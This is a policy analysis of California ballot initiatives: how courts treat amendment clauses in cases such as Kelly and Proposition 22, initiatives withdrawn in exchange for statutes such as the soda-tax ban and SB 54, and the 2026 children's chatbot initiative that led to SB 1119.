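Before applying an amendment clause, a court has to decide whether the new law amends the initiative. Legislators can sometimes legally pass a separate statute on the same subject without changing the initiative's text.

The leading case concerned Patrick Kelly, who had hepatitis C, ruptured disks and other ailments, and grew marijuana at his home near Los Angeles on a doctor's recommendation. In 2005 police found just over 12 ounces of dried marijuana there, along with growing plants. The Compassionate Use Act set no fixed limit, and courts had read it to allow whatever a patient reasonably needed. But in 2003 the legislature had passed a law limiting patients to eight ounces of dried marijuana and either six mature or twelve immature plants. A patient could exceed the eight ounces only if a doctor said that amount was too little.

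At trial, the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that twelve ounces was more than eight. The jury convicted Kelly of possession and cultivation, but an appeals court reversed.

The California Supreme Court agreed that the limits were unconstitutional when prosecutors used them against a patient's defense. It held that a law amends an initiative if it "changes an existing initiative statute by taking away from it." The Compassionate Use Act had given patients a right to a reasonable amount of marijuana, and the new law took away part of that right. Since the initiative had no amendment clause, only the voters could make that change.

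The legislators wanted to give police and patients a clear rule. The bill's author later called its application to all patients a drafting error and tried to fix it in 2004, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed the fix. The supreme court accepted that fixed limits might be sensible and thought that courts in any other state would almost certainly have upheld them. In California, however, even a useful clarification can be an unlawful amendment if it narrows a right that voters created.

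The court still allowed legislators to pass laws in a "related but distinct area", or on matters that the initiative neither authorizes nor prohibits. For example, after a 2000 initiative limited marriage to a man and a woman, an appeals court let the legislature create domestic partnerships. The court in *Kelly* also questioned older rulings that treated laws as amendments even when they covered situations the initiative had not reached. It left most of the 2003 law intact, including the identification cards that protect patients from arrest.

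For a protective initiative, this makes it easier to add protections than to remove them. A separate law that adds a new duty for companies may not count as an amendment, but one that reduces the protections the initiative gave people almost certainly will.

### Whether Proposition 24 sets a floor

Proposition 24's amendment clause, which Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 25. Amendment* reproduces, requires only a majority of each house and the governor's signature, the same as for an ordinary bill. All the extra protection therefore comes from the requirement that amendments further the law's purpose and intent "as set forth in Section 3".

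California Globe describes Section 3 as extensive. It opens with a general aim, "to further protect consumers' rights, including the constitutional right of privacy", then lists more specific principles, including eight on consumers' rights. The sponsors, Californians for Consumer Privacy, concluded in *Yes, Prop 24 Can Be Amended to Further Enhance Privacy* that legislators could still add protections.

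A simple majority of legislators could probably give consumers the right to sue over any violation, the main thing Mactaggart conceded in 2018. Opponents could argue that voters chose to rely on an agency instead, but adding another way to enforce people's rights fits easily with a law meant to protect those rights further.

Suppose the same majority revives the 2019 bill to narrow the definition of personal information. People could then see, delete or stop the sale of less of their data. Like the surety exemption, the bill would keep the law's rules but narrow what they cover. A court would probably strike it down, even if it passed unanimously. Judges can also use the California Secretary of State's official voter guide as evidence of the law's purpose, and supporters wrote there that "we need to make California privacy laws stronger."

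Proposition 24 exempts some data that other privacy laws already cover. The clause also lets legislators adjust these exemptions if the other laws "are amended to enhance privacy", and respond to a court ruling that part of the initiative is unconstitutional or preempted by federal law.

So Proposition 24 sets a floor, but an uneven one. Its principles also require officials to consider the effect on business and innovation, and companies could use this to defend a narrower rule as a better balance. *Amwest* suggests that such arguments have limits. Proposition 103 also had a business-friendly aim, encouraging competition, but the court still struck down an exemption for a competitive industry.

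Court rulings are harder to predict for bills that strengthen some privacy protections and weaken others. For example, a bill might give people a new right over their location data but exempt firms with fewer than 50 employees from the right to deletion. Legislators could argue that the bill improves privacy overall, while opponents could challenge the exemption alone. The court in *Amwest* judged an exemption that stood by itself, so the case doesn't settle how a judge should treat an exemption paired with a new protection.

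The simple-majority rule also has an advantage, because it leaves the law nearly as easy to strengthen as an ordinary statute but much harder to weaken. Under a two-thirds rule, 14 senators could have blocked any improvement, which would have given more weight to the opponents' fear of locking in a compromise.

### How Uber and Lyft used the same power

An amendment clause protects whatever voters approved, whether or not it was a good idea. A California initiative in the 1920s restricted land ownership by aliens ineligible for citizenship and allowed the legislature to amend it "in furtherance of its purpose". Legislators extended the restriction to using, cultivating and occupying land. In 1924 the state supreme court upheld the changes because they served the initiative's aim.

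Companies can use the same protection to avoid regulation. In 2019 the legislature passed AB 5, which made it harder for businesses to treat workers as independent contractors. In October 2020 an appeals court ruled against Uber and Lyft over how they classified their drivers. Less than two weeks later, 58.6 percent of voters approved Proposition 22, an initiative "heavily financed by Uber and Lyft", according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024).

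Proposition 22 made app-based drivers independent contractors if their companies met certain conditions, such as letting them choose their own hours. Drivers got minimum pay, accident insurance and, in some cases, help with health care costs. But they lost workers' compensation and other employee protections.

The drafters made this very hard to undo. An amendment needs a seven-eighths vote in each house, so 11 Assembly members or six senators can block one. It must also further the initiative's purpose, and the text states that any change to the section on drivers' status "does not further the purposes" of the law. Even a unanimous legislature can't change that section without voter approval. If a court strikes the section down, the rest of the initiative becomes invalid too, including the drivers' new benefits.

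The companies lost in the legislature by an ordinary vote, then won an election that gave them a rule no ordinary legislative vote could reverse. A sponsor who accepts a statute in place of an initiative should worry that the legislature can weaken the statute, and also that the companies can replace it by initiative and lock in the replacement.

### The challenge to Proposition 22

In 2021 several drivers and the Service Employees International Union asked a court to strike down Proposition 22. They cited the part of the California Constitution that gives the legislature "plenary power, unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" to create a workers' compensation system. They argued that if this power was unlimited, an initiative statute couldn't remove drivers from the system. The trial judge agreed and found the whole initiative invalid.

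A divided Court of Appeal reversed most of that ruling in 2023. It held that voters share the power to make workers' compensation law, so the section on drivers' status could stand. But it struck down two provisions that tried to define in advance which future laws would count as amendments, because they violated the separation of powers, according to the legal site JD Supra. Sponsors may set the vote needed for an amendment, but they can't extend that requirement to a future law on a related subject by declaring it an amendment.

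In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the California Supreme Court ruled only on the section of Proposition 22 that covers drivers' status. Justice Liu wrote for a unanimous court that the section did not conflict with the state constitution. He wrote that voters could also legislate on the subject and could undo what the legislature had done, because otherwise the legislature would have a "first-mover advantage".

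The two provisions that the Court of Appeal had struck down were not before the supreme court, so that part of the earlier ruling stood. Liu left open whether a law giving drivers workers' compensation would amend the initiative, since the legislature sometimes covers people who are not employees, such as certain volunteers. He also left open whether the seven-eighths rule can limit the legislature's power over workers' compensation, where the Attorney General had conceded that the rule "may be constitutionally problematic."

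The Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Upholds Prop 22* suggested that legislators might see this as an invitation. But the invitation is narrow because it depends on a special constitutional power over one subject, so the decision gives little help to anyone who wants to challenge a seven-eighths rule in a privacy law, for example.

### What an amendment clause can't prevent

Officials who write the detailed rules under an initiative can change how it works in ways that the legislature can't. Proposition 103 called for car insurance rates based mainly on a driver's safety record and mileage. Quackenbush's regulations let other factors, such as the driver's zip code, count for more. According to Consumer Watchdog, a trial court found that this violated the initiative, but in 2000 an appeals court upheld the rules as a "lawful choice among imperfect options." Croskey's ruling had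 protected the commissioner's discretion from the legislature, but the commissioner could still use it in the insurers' favor. The privacy agency similarly narrowed its rules on automated decisions without any change to Proposition 24.

Weak enforcement is even harder to challenge. According to Consumer Watchdog, an economist working for the Proposition 103 Enforcement Project estimated that premiums would have been $100 a year lower in 1995 and 1996 if Quackenbush had enforced the limits on profits. The group opposed Quackenbush, so the figure may be too high. Even if the figure is right, an amendment clause offers no remedy, because nobody had amended the law.

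Legislators can also underfund the agency that carries out an initiative, though courts have set some limits. In 1978 an appeals court struck down budget conditions that restricted how officials could carry out audits required by an initiative. A challenge to a budget that was merely too small would probably be harder to win. Drafters can reduce the risk by writing funding into the initiative. Proposition 103 charges insurers a fee to cover its costs, and Proposition 24 guarantees its agency a minimum budget.

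Voters can always amend or repeal the law themselves, and no purpose test or supermajority requirement applies to them. A company can pay for a new initiative, as Uber and Lyft did. The legislature can also put an amendment or repeal on the ballot by majority vote, so an industry with enough support there could skip gathering signatures and spend its money on the campaign.

Finally, California's voters can't override federal law. After they approved medical marijuana in 1996, patients could still face federal charges, as could doctors who helped them obtain the drug. The California Medical Association advised its members not to tell patients how much to take. The state's courts protected the initiative from the legislature, but they had no power over the federal ban.

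## Other California measures withdrawn for a law, and whether the deals held

A sponsor who trades an initiative for a statute gets no amendment clause to protect the law. Mactaggart and Ross had none in 2018, and neither did the sponsors of most other California measures that ended in a deal. The outcomes of those deals give some idea of how well a law lasts without that protection.

Proponents have withdrawn 19 measures since 2014, including five in June 2026, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The first, withdrawn in 2016, would have raised the minimum wage to $15 by 2021 (California Secretary of State, *Proponents Withdraw Measure that was Eligible for California's November 2016 Ballot*, 2016). The total includes two referendums, which became eligible for withdrawal under a change the legislature made in 2023.

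The practice has become more common. Ballotpedia (2024) reported that 12 initiatives and referendums qualified in the 2024 election cycle and that proponents withdrew six. The California Supreme Court removed another, so five reached the voters. These counts leave out threatened initiatives that ended before officials verified the signatures, including the 2026 chatbot initiative.

| Year | Who made the threat | What they withdrew | What they got | What has happened since |
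|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Alastair Mactaggart and Mary Ross | Privacy initiative | The CCPA | Largely intact until voters rewrote it in 2020 |
| 2018 | Beverage industry | Two-thirds vote for local taxes | Ban on new local soda taxes until 2031 | Courts struck down the penalty; one city has passed a tax |
| 2018 | Paint companies | Public funding for lead-paint cleanup | Legislators shelved three bills | No new law to weaken |
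| 2022 | Environmentalists and a waste company | Fee and limits on single-use plastic | SB 54 | Governor sent the rules back; both sides are suing |
| 2022 | Advocates for injured patients | Much higher malpractice damages | AB 35, with a smaller increase | Caps set to rise every January |
| 2023 | Fast-food industry | Referendum on a wage and labor law | A compromise bill | Too early to judge |
| 2024 | Business groups | Repeal of PAGA, which lets workers sue over labor violations | Changes to PAGA | Too early to judge |
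| 2026 | Uber and trial lawyers, against each other | Two measures on crash lawsuits and passenger safety | Agreed terms in SB 623 | Too early to judge |
| 2026 | Hospitals and a health workers' union, against each other | Two measures on union spending and executive pay | An agreement between them | Too early to judge |
| 2026 | Business and taxpayer groups | Two-thirds vote for some local taxes, partly retroactive | A milder measure on the November ballot | Left to the voters |

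### The soda-tax ban

Berkeley voters approved a tax on distributors of sugary drinks in 2014, and San Francisco, Oakland and Albany soon followed. By 2017 soft drink companies had spent more than $40 million fighting such taxes one city at a time, according to Santa Cruz Local. To stop soda taxes, the companies then put nearly $9 million into a state initiative that would have required two-thirds of voters, instead of a simple majority, to approve almost any local tax.

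Only four cities were considering a soda tax, but all 482 cities in the state stood to lose from the initiative. Mayors called Governor Brown to support a compromise, according to his letter quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023). Brown called the initiative "an abomination" and signed the substitute statute to get rid of it. The statute banned new local taxes on groceries, including soda, until 2031. Public health groups had no part in the negotiations and were stunned when the bill appeared the weekend before the vote, the Los Angeles Times reported.

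The ban might not bind charter cities, which are cities that have adopted their own charters. California's constitution lets them run their own municipal affairs, including local taxes. A state law overrides a charter city's law only if it addresses a statewide concern and interferes no more than necessary.

The statute dealt with this through a penalty that applied only if a charter city won its case. If a court found that the city's soda tax conflicted with the ban but was a valid use of the city's constitutional powers, the state would stop administering the city's sales taxes, and the city would lose all the revenue.

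The penalty deterred local soda taxes for years. In Stockton, where sales taxes made up about 35 percent of general fund revenue, a nonprofit gave up on a soda tax after gathering more than 6,000 signatures for it. Santa Cruz took a soda tax off its 2018 ballot. In 2021 its council reconsidered the tax and concluded that the penalty was probably unconstitutional, but would not risk a fifth of the city's general fund revenue to test that.

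A health nonprofit, Cultiva La Salud, and a Santa Cruz council member, Martine Watkins, sued the state. Business groups argued that the court should wait until a city had passed a tax. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument because it would let the state shield any law from review by setting a penalty so severe that nobody dared to break the law. In March 2023, the appeals court agreed with the trial court that the penalty was unenforceable, but the ban remained.

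Santa Cruz voters then passed a soda tax in November 2024 with 52 percent of the vote, after the industry spent $2.8 million against it. The American Beverage Association sued. The City of Santa Cruz's *Court Rules in Favor of Santa Cruz SSB Tax* (2026) reports that a Sacramento judge ruled for the city on June 29, 2026, and that the city expects an appeal. Other cities have been watching the case to see whether they can propose their own taxes, according to *A Victory for Local Voters and SSB Taxes* (2026), a statement by ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group that supported Santa Cruz. If higher courts agree with the judge, the ban will mainly restrict counties and cities without charters.

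The soda industry still got a good return on its $9 million, because the campaign for new soda taxes stopped for six years, mostly because of a clause that courts eventually struck down. The surety companies' exemption from Proposition 103 also lasted for years before a court struck it down.

Legislators got less from the deal. It satisfied the companies that had paid for the 2018 initiative, but other groups still wanted its provisions. The California Business Roundtable, the initiative's formal sponsor, soon backed a largely identical initiative. After the California Supreme Court removed that measure from the 2024 ballot, the Roundtable and an anti-tax group, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, qualified another for 2026. They withdrew it when legislators agreed to put a milder constitutional amendment before the voters.

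### The lead-paint standoff

Paint companies tried something similar in 2018 and got much less. An appeals court had held them responsible for cleaning up lead paint in older homes in ten cities and counties. They proposed an initiative to overturn the ruling and pay for the cleanup with $2 billion in public borrowing.

Legislators responded with three bills to penalize the industry. In the last week before the deadline, the companies offered to pay $500 million in return for an end to their liability, and named Assemblyman Tim Grayson as the author of the bill. Grayson said he had not known about this. The companies withdrew the initiative, and in exchange legislators put the three bills on hold, which left both sides roughly where they had started.

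The legislature had created a threat of its own and bargained it away without giving up anything else. This tactic is harder to use against a sponsor like Mactaggart, who had no business in the industry he wanted to regulate.

### SB 54 and the fight over its rules

The plastics deal of 2022 is the closest parallel to the privacy deal. Bills to cut plastic waste had failed in 2019 and 2020, so some of the environmentalists behind them turned to the ballot. Recology, a San Francisco waste company, gave $3.8 million of the roughly $4.3 million that supporters raised, according to Ballotpedia's *California Plastic Waste Reduction Regulations Initiative (2022)*. The initiative would have charged businesses up to one cent for each piece of single-use plastic packaging and foodware, and given broad powers to CalRecycle, the state's recycling agency.

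The substitute, SB 54, passed the Assembly 63–1 and the Senate 29–0. By 2032, producers must make all single-use packaging recyclable or compostable, recycle 65 percent of the plastic packaging and cut its use by 25 percent. They must also pay $5 billion over ten years toward repairing the damage from plastic. The initiative would have required packaging to be recyclable by 2030, CalMatters reported.

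The sponsors had also wanted CalRecycle, not the industry, to decide how to reach the targets. SB 54 instead gave much of the work to an organization that producers run. A coalition of environmental justice groups doubted that an industry would willingly take "the starring role in its own demise".

Business groups said openly why they preferred the statute. In CalChamber's *Years of Discussions Yield Far-Reaching Packaging Deal* (2022), the chamber's president said it "allows the Legislature to make changes to the proposal in the future". The American Chemistry Council, which represents plastics makers, said it would now work with lawmakers and regulators on how the state carried out the law.

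Most of SB 54 could not work until CalRecycle wrote rules for it. In December 2024, a CalChamber-led coalition of more than 36 groups complained to Governor Newsom about the draft rules, according to CalChamber's *CalRecycle Delays Draft Plastic Recycling Rules* (2025). CalRecycle had until March 7, 2025 to submit its rules for approval or start again. Newsom told it to start again to minimize costs for small businesses and working families, according to E&E News' *Newsom orders redo of landmark plastic recycling rules*.

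The new draft exempted packaging regulated by the U.S. Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers tell governor and waste agency to follow the law on plastic* (2025) reports that legislators objected that such blanket exemptions were "contrary to the statute" and that producers could decide which products the law covered. Newsom's spokesman called the draft a step in the right direction.

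CalRecycle withdrew its proposed rules again in January 2026, then resubmitted them in March. They took effect on May 1, 2026, according to CalRecycle's *SB 54 Plastic Pollution Prevention and Packaging Producer Responsibility Act Permanent Regulations*. That was almost four years after Newsom signed the law and 20 months before its first recycling target, 30 percent by January 2028.

Environmental groups sued on June 2. Two of them, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and Californians Against Waste, had helped negotiate SB 54, according to E&E News' *Green groups prepare lawsuit over weakened California recycling rules*. Their main complaint is about chemical recycling, which breaks plastic down with heat or chemicals. Under SB 54, methods that produce significant amounts of hazardous waste don't count as recycling. The final rules allow them to count if the plant has a permit for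 its waste, however much it produces, according to NRDC's *Environmental Groups File Suit Against CA's Weakened Plastic Pollution Regulations*. The groups also object that companies can keep packaging out of the program indefinitely by claiming a conflict with federal law.

Such rules can weaken a recycling target while leaving the required percentage unchanged. In a simplified example, producers sell 100 tons of plastic packaging and must recycle 65 percent, or 65 tons. If the rules exempt 20 tons, producers must recycle 65 percent of the remaining 80, or 52 tons. If 10 of those 52 tons can go to a chemical plant that the statute was meant to exclude, ordinary recycling has to handle only 42.

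Opponents of the law also went to court. On June 22, a wholesalers' association and 17 states led by Nebraska challenged SB 54 under the US Constitution (Edwards, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *States, Industry Groups and Environmental Advocates Challenge California Plastics Rule*). They argue, among other things, that the state cannot let a private organization set fees and enforce rules. The 2022 compromise may have made the law easier to attack by giving the producers' organization that role, over the objections of environmental groups. The rules remained in force while both cases went ahead.

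The initiative might not have done better. It also relied on CalRecycle to write the rules, and a governor worried about costs could have sent those back too. Voter approval did not stop the privacy agency from narrowing its rules on automated decisions. But the initiative's sponsors could have kept the earlier deadline and avoided the dispute over the producers' organization.

### Malpractice, fast food and workers' lawsuits

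Since 1975 California had capped pain and suffering awards in medical malpractice cases at $250,000. An initiative for the 2022 ballot would have adjusted the cap for inflation, to about $1.3 million, and let juries exceed it in cases of death or permanent injury.

In *MICRA revised* (2022), Craig Peters, who negotiated for the trial lawyers, describes how the lawyers and the initiative's backers reached an agreement in principle with doctors and insurers in March 2022. Groups from both sides then jointly sponsored AB 35, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 35 (Reyes)* (2022), found no known opposition. Newsom signed the bill on May 23, more than five weeks before the deadline to withdraw the initiative.

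AB 35 covers cases filed since the start of 2023. The limit began that year at $350,000 and rises by $40,000 every January until it reaches $750,000. For deaths, the limit began at $500,000 and rises by $50,000 a year to $1 million. From 2034 both limits grow by 2 percent a year. On this schedule, the 2026 limits are $470,000 and $650,000. They apply to any case that ends in a judgment, arbitration award or settlement in 2026, even if it was filed in 2023. Patients got far less than the initiative offered, but no agency has to write rules or find money before the limits go up.

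In the 2023 fast-food deal, the industry bargained with a referendum that could have overturned a law the legislature had already passed. Its campaign raised $71.7 million, more than any other campaign that cycle whose measure was withdrawn or disqualified. The legislature passed a compromise bill, and the industry became the first to use the new right to withdraw a referendum.

In 2024, the oil industry became the next to withdraw a referendum, dropping its challenge to a ban on drilling near homes and schools. Ballotpedia lists this as a change in strategy, but there was also some bargaining. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan agreed to amend a related bill, according to a news report on the California Senate website. The industry said it would sue, so withdrawing the referendum did not end the dispute.

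In 2024, business groups proposed an initiative to repeal the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets workers sue employers over labor violations. Christopher recounts in *Last-minute deal-making on measures* that they withdrew it after agreeing with unions on changes to the law. Companies had accepted the 2018 privacy law to avoid a broad right to sue, whereas the PAGA initiative targeted a right that workers already had and ultimately kept in modified form.

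### The deals of June 2026

Uber and the state's trial lawyers each qualified an initiative aimed at the other. Uber's measure would have limited lawyers' fees and the medical costs that car crash victims could recover. The lawyers' measure would have made Uber more liable for sexual misconduct against riders and drivers. Uber had set aside about $78 million for its campaign and the lawyers had raised $77 million, according to CalMatters.

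They settled on SB 623. Its cap on medical costs covers only ride-hailing crashes in which the victim got treatment on credit against a future settlement. Uber dropped the fee limits and accepted yearly background checks on drivers. The two sides had roughly equal budgets, and each could save a great deal of money by withdrawing its own initiative.

Hospitals and a health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, also withdrew measures aimed at each other. The union's measure would have capped hospital executives' pay at $450,000, and the hospitals' measure would have required unions to get members' approval for spending on ballot measures. The California Hospital Association (2026) announced the withdrawals as part of an agreement with the unions.

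In its deal with the Roundtable and the taxpayers' association, the legislature instead put a constitutional amendment on the November ballot that would require two-thirds of voters to approve special taxes proposed by local initiative. Unlike the sponsors' own measure, it would not undo taxes that voters had already approved. The sponsors still had to win an election, but if they won, legislators could not reverse the result without going back to the voters. A 2020 initiative on property taxes was also replaced by a compromise amendment on the ballot.

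### Why some deals lasted better than others

Details written into a statute seem to last better than those left to an agency. AB 35 sets a dollar limit for every year until 2033, and a judge can apply it without waiting for anyone else to act. Even SB 54's main targets for 2032 are still the ones legislators passed, and the fight has been over the definitions that decide which packaging counts and what qualifies as recycling. The privacy law followed the same pattern after Proposition 24.

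A deal is also more likely to hold if it only requires the government not to act. The soda companies wanted cities not to tax soda, and the paint companies settled for legislators not passing three bills. Neither group needed a budget or a willing governor. SB 54's sponsors needed both for a decade, which gave their opponents many more chances to weaken the law.

Nearly every deal on the list had organized beneficiaries, so their presence is only a limited explanation of which deals held. Environmental groups watched SB 54 closely and still could not prevent the new exemptions, but they had the lawyers to challenge the rules within about a month, just as the beverage industry could sue Santa Cruz. A law whose beneficiaries were not organized would probably lose such disputes without anyone noticing.

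The groups that withdrew measures differ more in their ability to threaten another one. Four years after AB 35, the trial lawyers raised $77 million for another initiative, so doctors and insurers have reason to leave the malpractice limits alone. The plastics campaign got about 90 percent of its money from one waste company, while Oceana, an environmental group that joined the 2026 lawsuit, had given $50,000. Without another large donor, the campaign's backers could not easily return to the ballot. A lawsuit is cheaper, but it can only enforce what SB 54 already requires.

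These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and a list of withdrawn initiatives includes only deals that were reached. When talks fail, the initiative goes to the voters, as one on local rent control did in 2018. In 2026 SEIU-UHW offered to cut its proposed tax on billionaires from 5 percent to 2 percent, but Newsom refused, and the original measure went on the ballot. Lawsuits also attract more attention than years without conflict, so the lack of a prominent fight over AB 35 is only weak evidence that the deal has held.

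The laws also differ in difficulty. AB 35 changes a few numbers that courts were already applying. SB 54 covers up to 5,741 producers and thousands of kinds of packaging, and its drafters could not have settled every technical question in the last week of June. They could have defined the hazardous waste exclusion more tightly, but they would still have needed an agency to write most of the rules.

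## The 2026 chatbot initiative that gave way to a stronger law

In February 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media stopped campaigning for an initiative on children and chatbots, long before it could have qualified for the ballot. The legislature took up the subject instead, and in September Governor Newsom signed a law that was stricter than the initiative in most respects. Of all AI proposals, this one has come closest to repeating the 2018 privacy deal, although OpenAI was sponsoring the initiative, whereas technology companies paid to fight the one in 2018.

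### A veto and two rival initiatives

In 2025 California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have gone further by barring companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

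Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, though he said he was committed to developing another bill the following year. Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064. On October 13, in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), it blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." Nine days later, its chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative, which the governor could not veto.

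Steyer's measure would have kept minors off certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day, and set damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media, according to Ballotpedia. The legislature could have amended it by a simple majority. In December the state cleared it for signature gathering under a title ending in "Initiative Statute", as Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*.

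On December 5, OpenAI filed a measure competing with Steyer's. It largely repeated SB 243, according to CalMatters, and critics called it a manipulative attempt to block stronger rules. Each measure had a clause saying that if both passed, only the one with more votes would become law.

OpenAI's measure would also have made the rules harder to amend. SB 243 is an ordinary statute, so a majority of legislators can strengthen it. If voters had approved much the same rules as an initiative, amending them would have taken a two-thirds vote in each house. A company could therefore have benefited from an initiative that added almost nothing to existing law.

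### The merger of January 9

On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors announced that they would support a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They had filed it the day before as an amendment to initiative 25-0036, according to the cover letter to Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). Initiative 25-0036 was almost certainly OpenAI's, because the 35-day period for amending Common Sense Media's initiative had ended in November.

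The sponsors saved about five weeks by amending a pending initiative rather than filing a new one. If they had filed a new one on January 8, the state's reviews could have lasted until mid-March, only five weeks before the recommended date for submitting signatures. With the amended initiative, Chris Lehane of OpenAI expected to start gathering signatures in early February, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

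Common Sense Media gave up the private right of action that its first measure had included, so the Attorney General would enforce the new rules. It also dropped the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. OpenAI accepted several requirements that its own measure had lacked, including age estimation, independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children.

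Steyer said the groups had merged their measures "rather than confuse voters". He told KQED, in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, that polls showed voters of every party overwhelmingly supported stronger protections. But a popular measure could still have lost to a rival with more money. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the merged measure on the ballot, according to a report carried by MEXC. That is more than the average cost of a California petition drive in 2024.

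From the start, Steyer was open to dropping the initiative in favor of a law. He told Axios that ideally legislators would pass similar rules quickly, which would "save us a lot of money from running a ballot initiative." He expected them to pass a comparable package "very soon." Common Sense Media (2026) promised to protect children "by quick action in the legislature or by the voters in November."

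Legislators welcomed the agreement but wanted to write the law themselves. In a statement, *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, Padilla thanked Newsom for pushing the two sides to keep talking but objected to putting the rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise. CalMatters also described the measure as a constitutional amendment and reported that it needed 874,641 signatures.

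Both were mistaken. The measure would have amended the Business and Professions Code, and Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* lists it as a statute needing 546,651 signatures. Legislators could therefore have amended it without another public vote, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house and the governor's signature.

### How the campaign ended

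The main opposition came from other groups that wanted to protect children. In early February, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California criticized the measure in a letter to legislators. They argued that it defined harm too narrowly by leaving out mental and emotional distress, and that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

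John Bennett, who runs CITED, also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been lobbying alongside him. The strategy puzzled Bennett, who said sponsors usually propose something extremely strong and then use it to bargain with the legislature. Common Sense Media had proposed a strong measure in October, but by January it had already made its main concessions to OpenAI. Legislators who started from the merged measure would have been starting from a compromise.

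Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but it did not answer these objections directly.

The campaign was over by February 12, when two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), said they were glad that OpenAI had "decided not to go through with" the initiative. They added that a broad coalition had been ready to oppose it and would also oppose any bill that copied it. Common Sense Media had met with opponents that month, and the sponsors then turned to negotiating with the legislature.

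The opposition was probably the main reason the sponsors stopped. A campaign to protect children is hard to run when children's groups are campaigning against it, especially if the company paying for it faces lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. The sponsors also had a reasonable alternative, since Newsom and the legislators who introduced the two 2025 bills wanted a new law.

But OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the measure. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged the company to "fully withdraw" it. The coalition noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, and wrote in its letter, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." By mid-April the sponsors had run out of time to qualify the measure for the November ballot in the usual way.

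There is no sign that legislators promised anything in return for the halt. Padilla did not introduce the eventual law, SB 1119, until February 17, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1119* (2026). The Assembly committee called it an "author-sponsored bill" and mentioned no deal. SB 1119 also has no clause making it take effect only if the sponsors withdrew their initiative, as the 2018 privacy bill did. The chatbot initiative's sponsors may have had informal assurances that legislators would act, but Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had already said publicly that they wanted to.

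OpenAI kept lobbying through the initiative's campaign committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. A January filing by OpenAI (2026) included the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. Yet some child safety advocates who worked with the coalition did not know OpenAI was funding it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The information was public, but a small nonprofit is unlikely to search state lobbying records before answering an email.

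### Seven months in the legislature

SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill used much of the initiative's framework, including risk assessments, parental controls, a crisis protocol and audits. CITED, which had opposed the initiative, supported SB 1119. Encode supported it too but wanted it stronger.

Business groups opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. Even so, CalChamber, in its letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), praised the bill for keeping the subject in the legislature, "where it belongs", and contrasted it with the ballot proposals. CalChamber had also preferred legislation to initiatives on both privacy and plastics.

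OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the talks were sometimes heated and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the bill because it does not allow users under 18. This overstates the exemption, because under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that bars children must still check users' ages or give everyone the children's protections, and must publish an account of how it does so.

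The last substantial changes to the bill came on Friday, August 28. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that one of them narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI's chief executive had tried to contact the governor about the bill, but it is unclear whether he influenced the amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

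OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), has the same date. Both houses passed the bill the following Monday, just after the 72-hour waiting period ended, so the companies and families who disliked Friday's changes had one weekend to object. The vote was 64–4 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate, according to *A Victory for Children*, a statement from Padilla's office. Newsom signed the bill on September 10.

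Legislators named the bill Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, supported it.

### The initiative and the statute compared

The table includes the version that the Assembly committee considered on July 1, because several of its strongest provisions did not survive.

| Term | Merged initiative | SB 1119 in July | SB 1119 as signed |
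|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that companies must assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial and severe emotional harm; serious privacy violations; illegal discrimination | Same as in July |
| Private suits over new duties | None | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, for violations of the main safeguards |
| Alerts to a linked parent | In a "timely manner", if there is a material risk of severe harm | Within 12 hours, if there is a substantial risk of any covered harm | If self-harm is imminent, alert the parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
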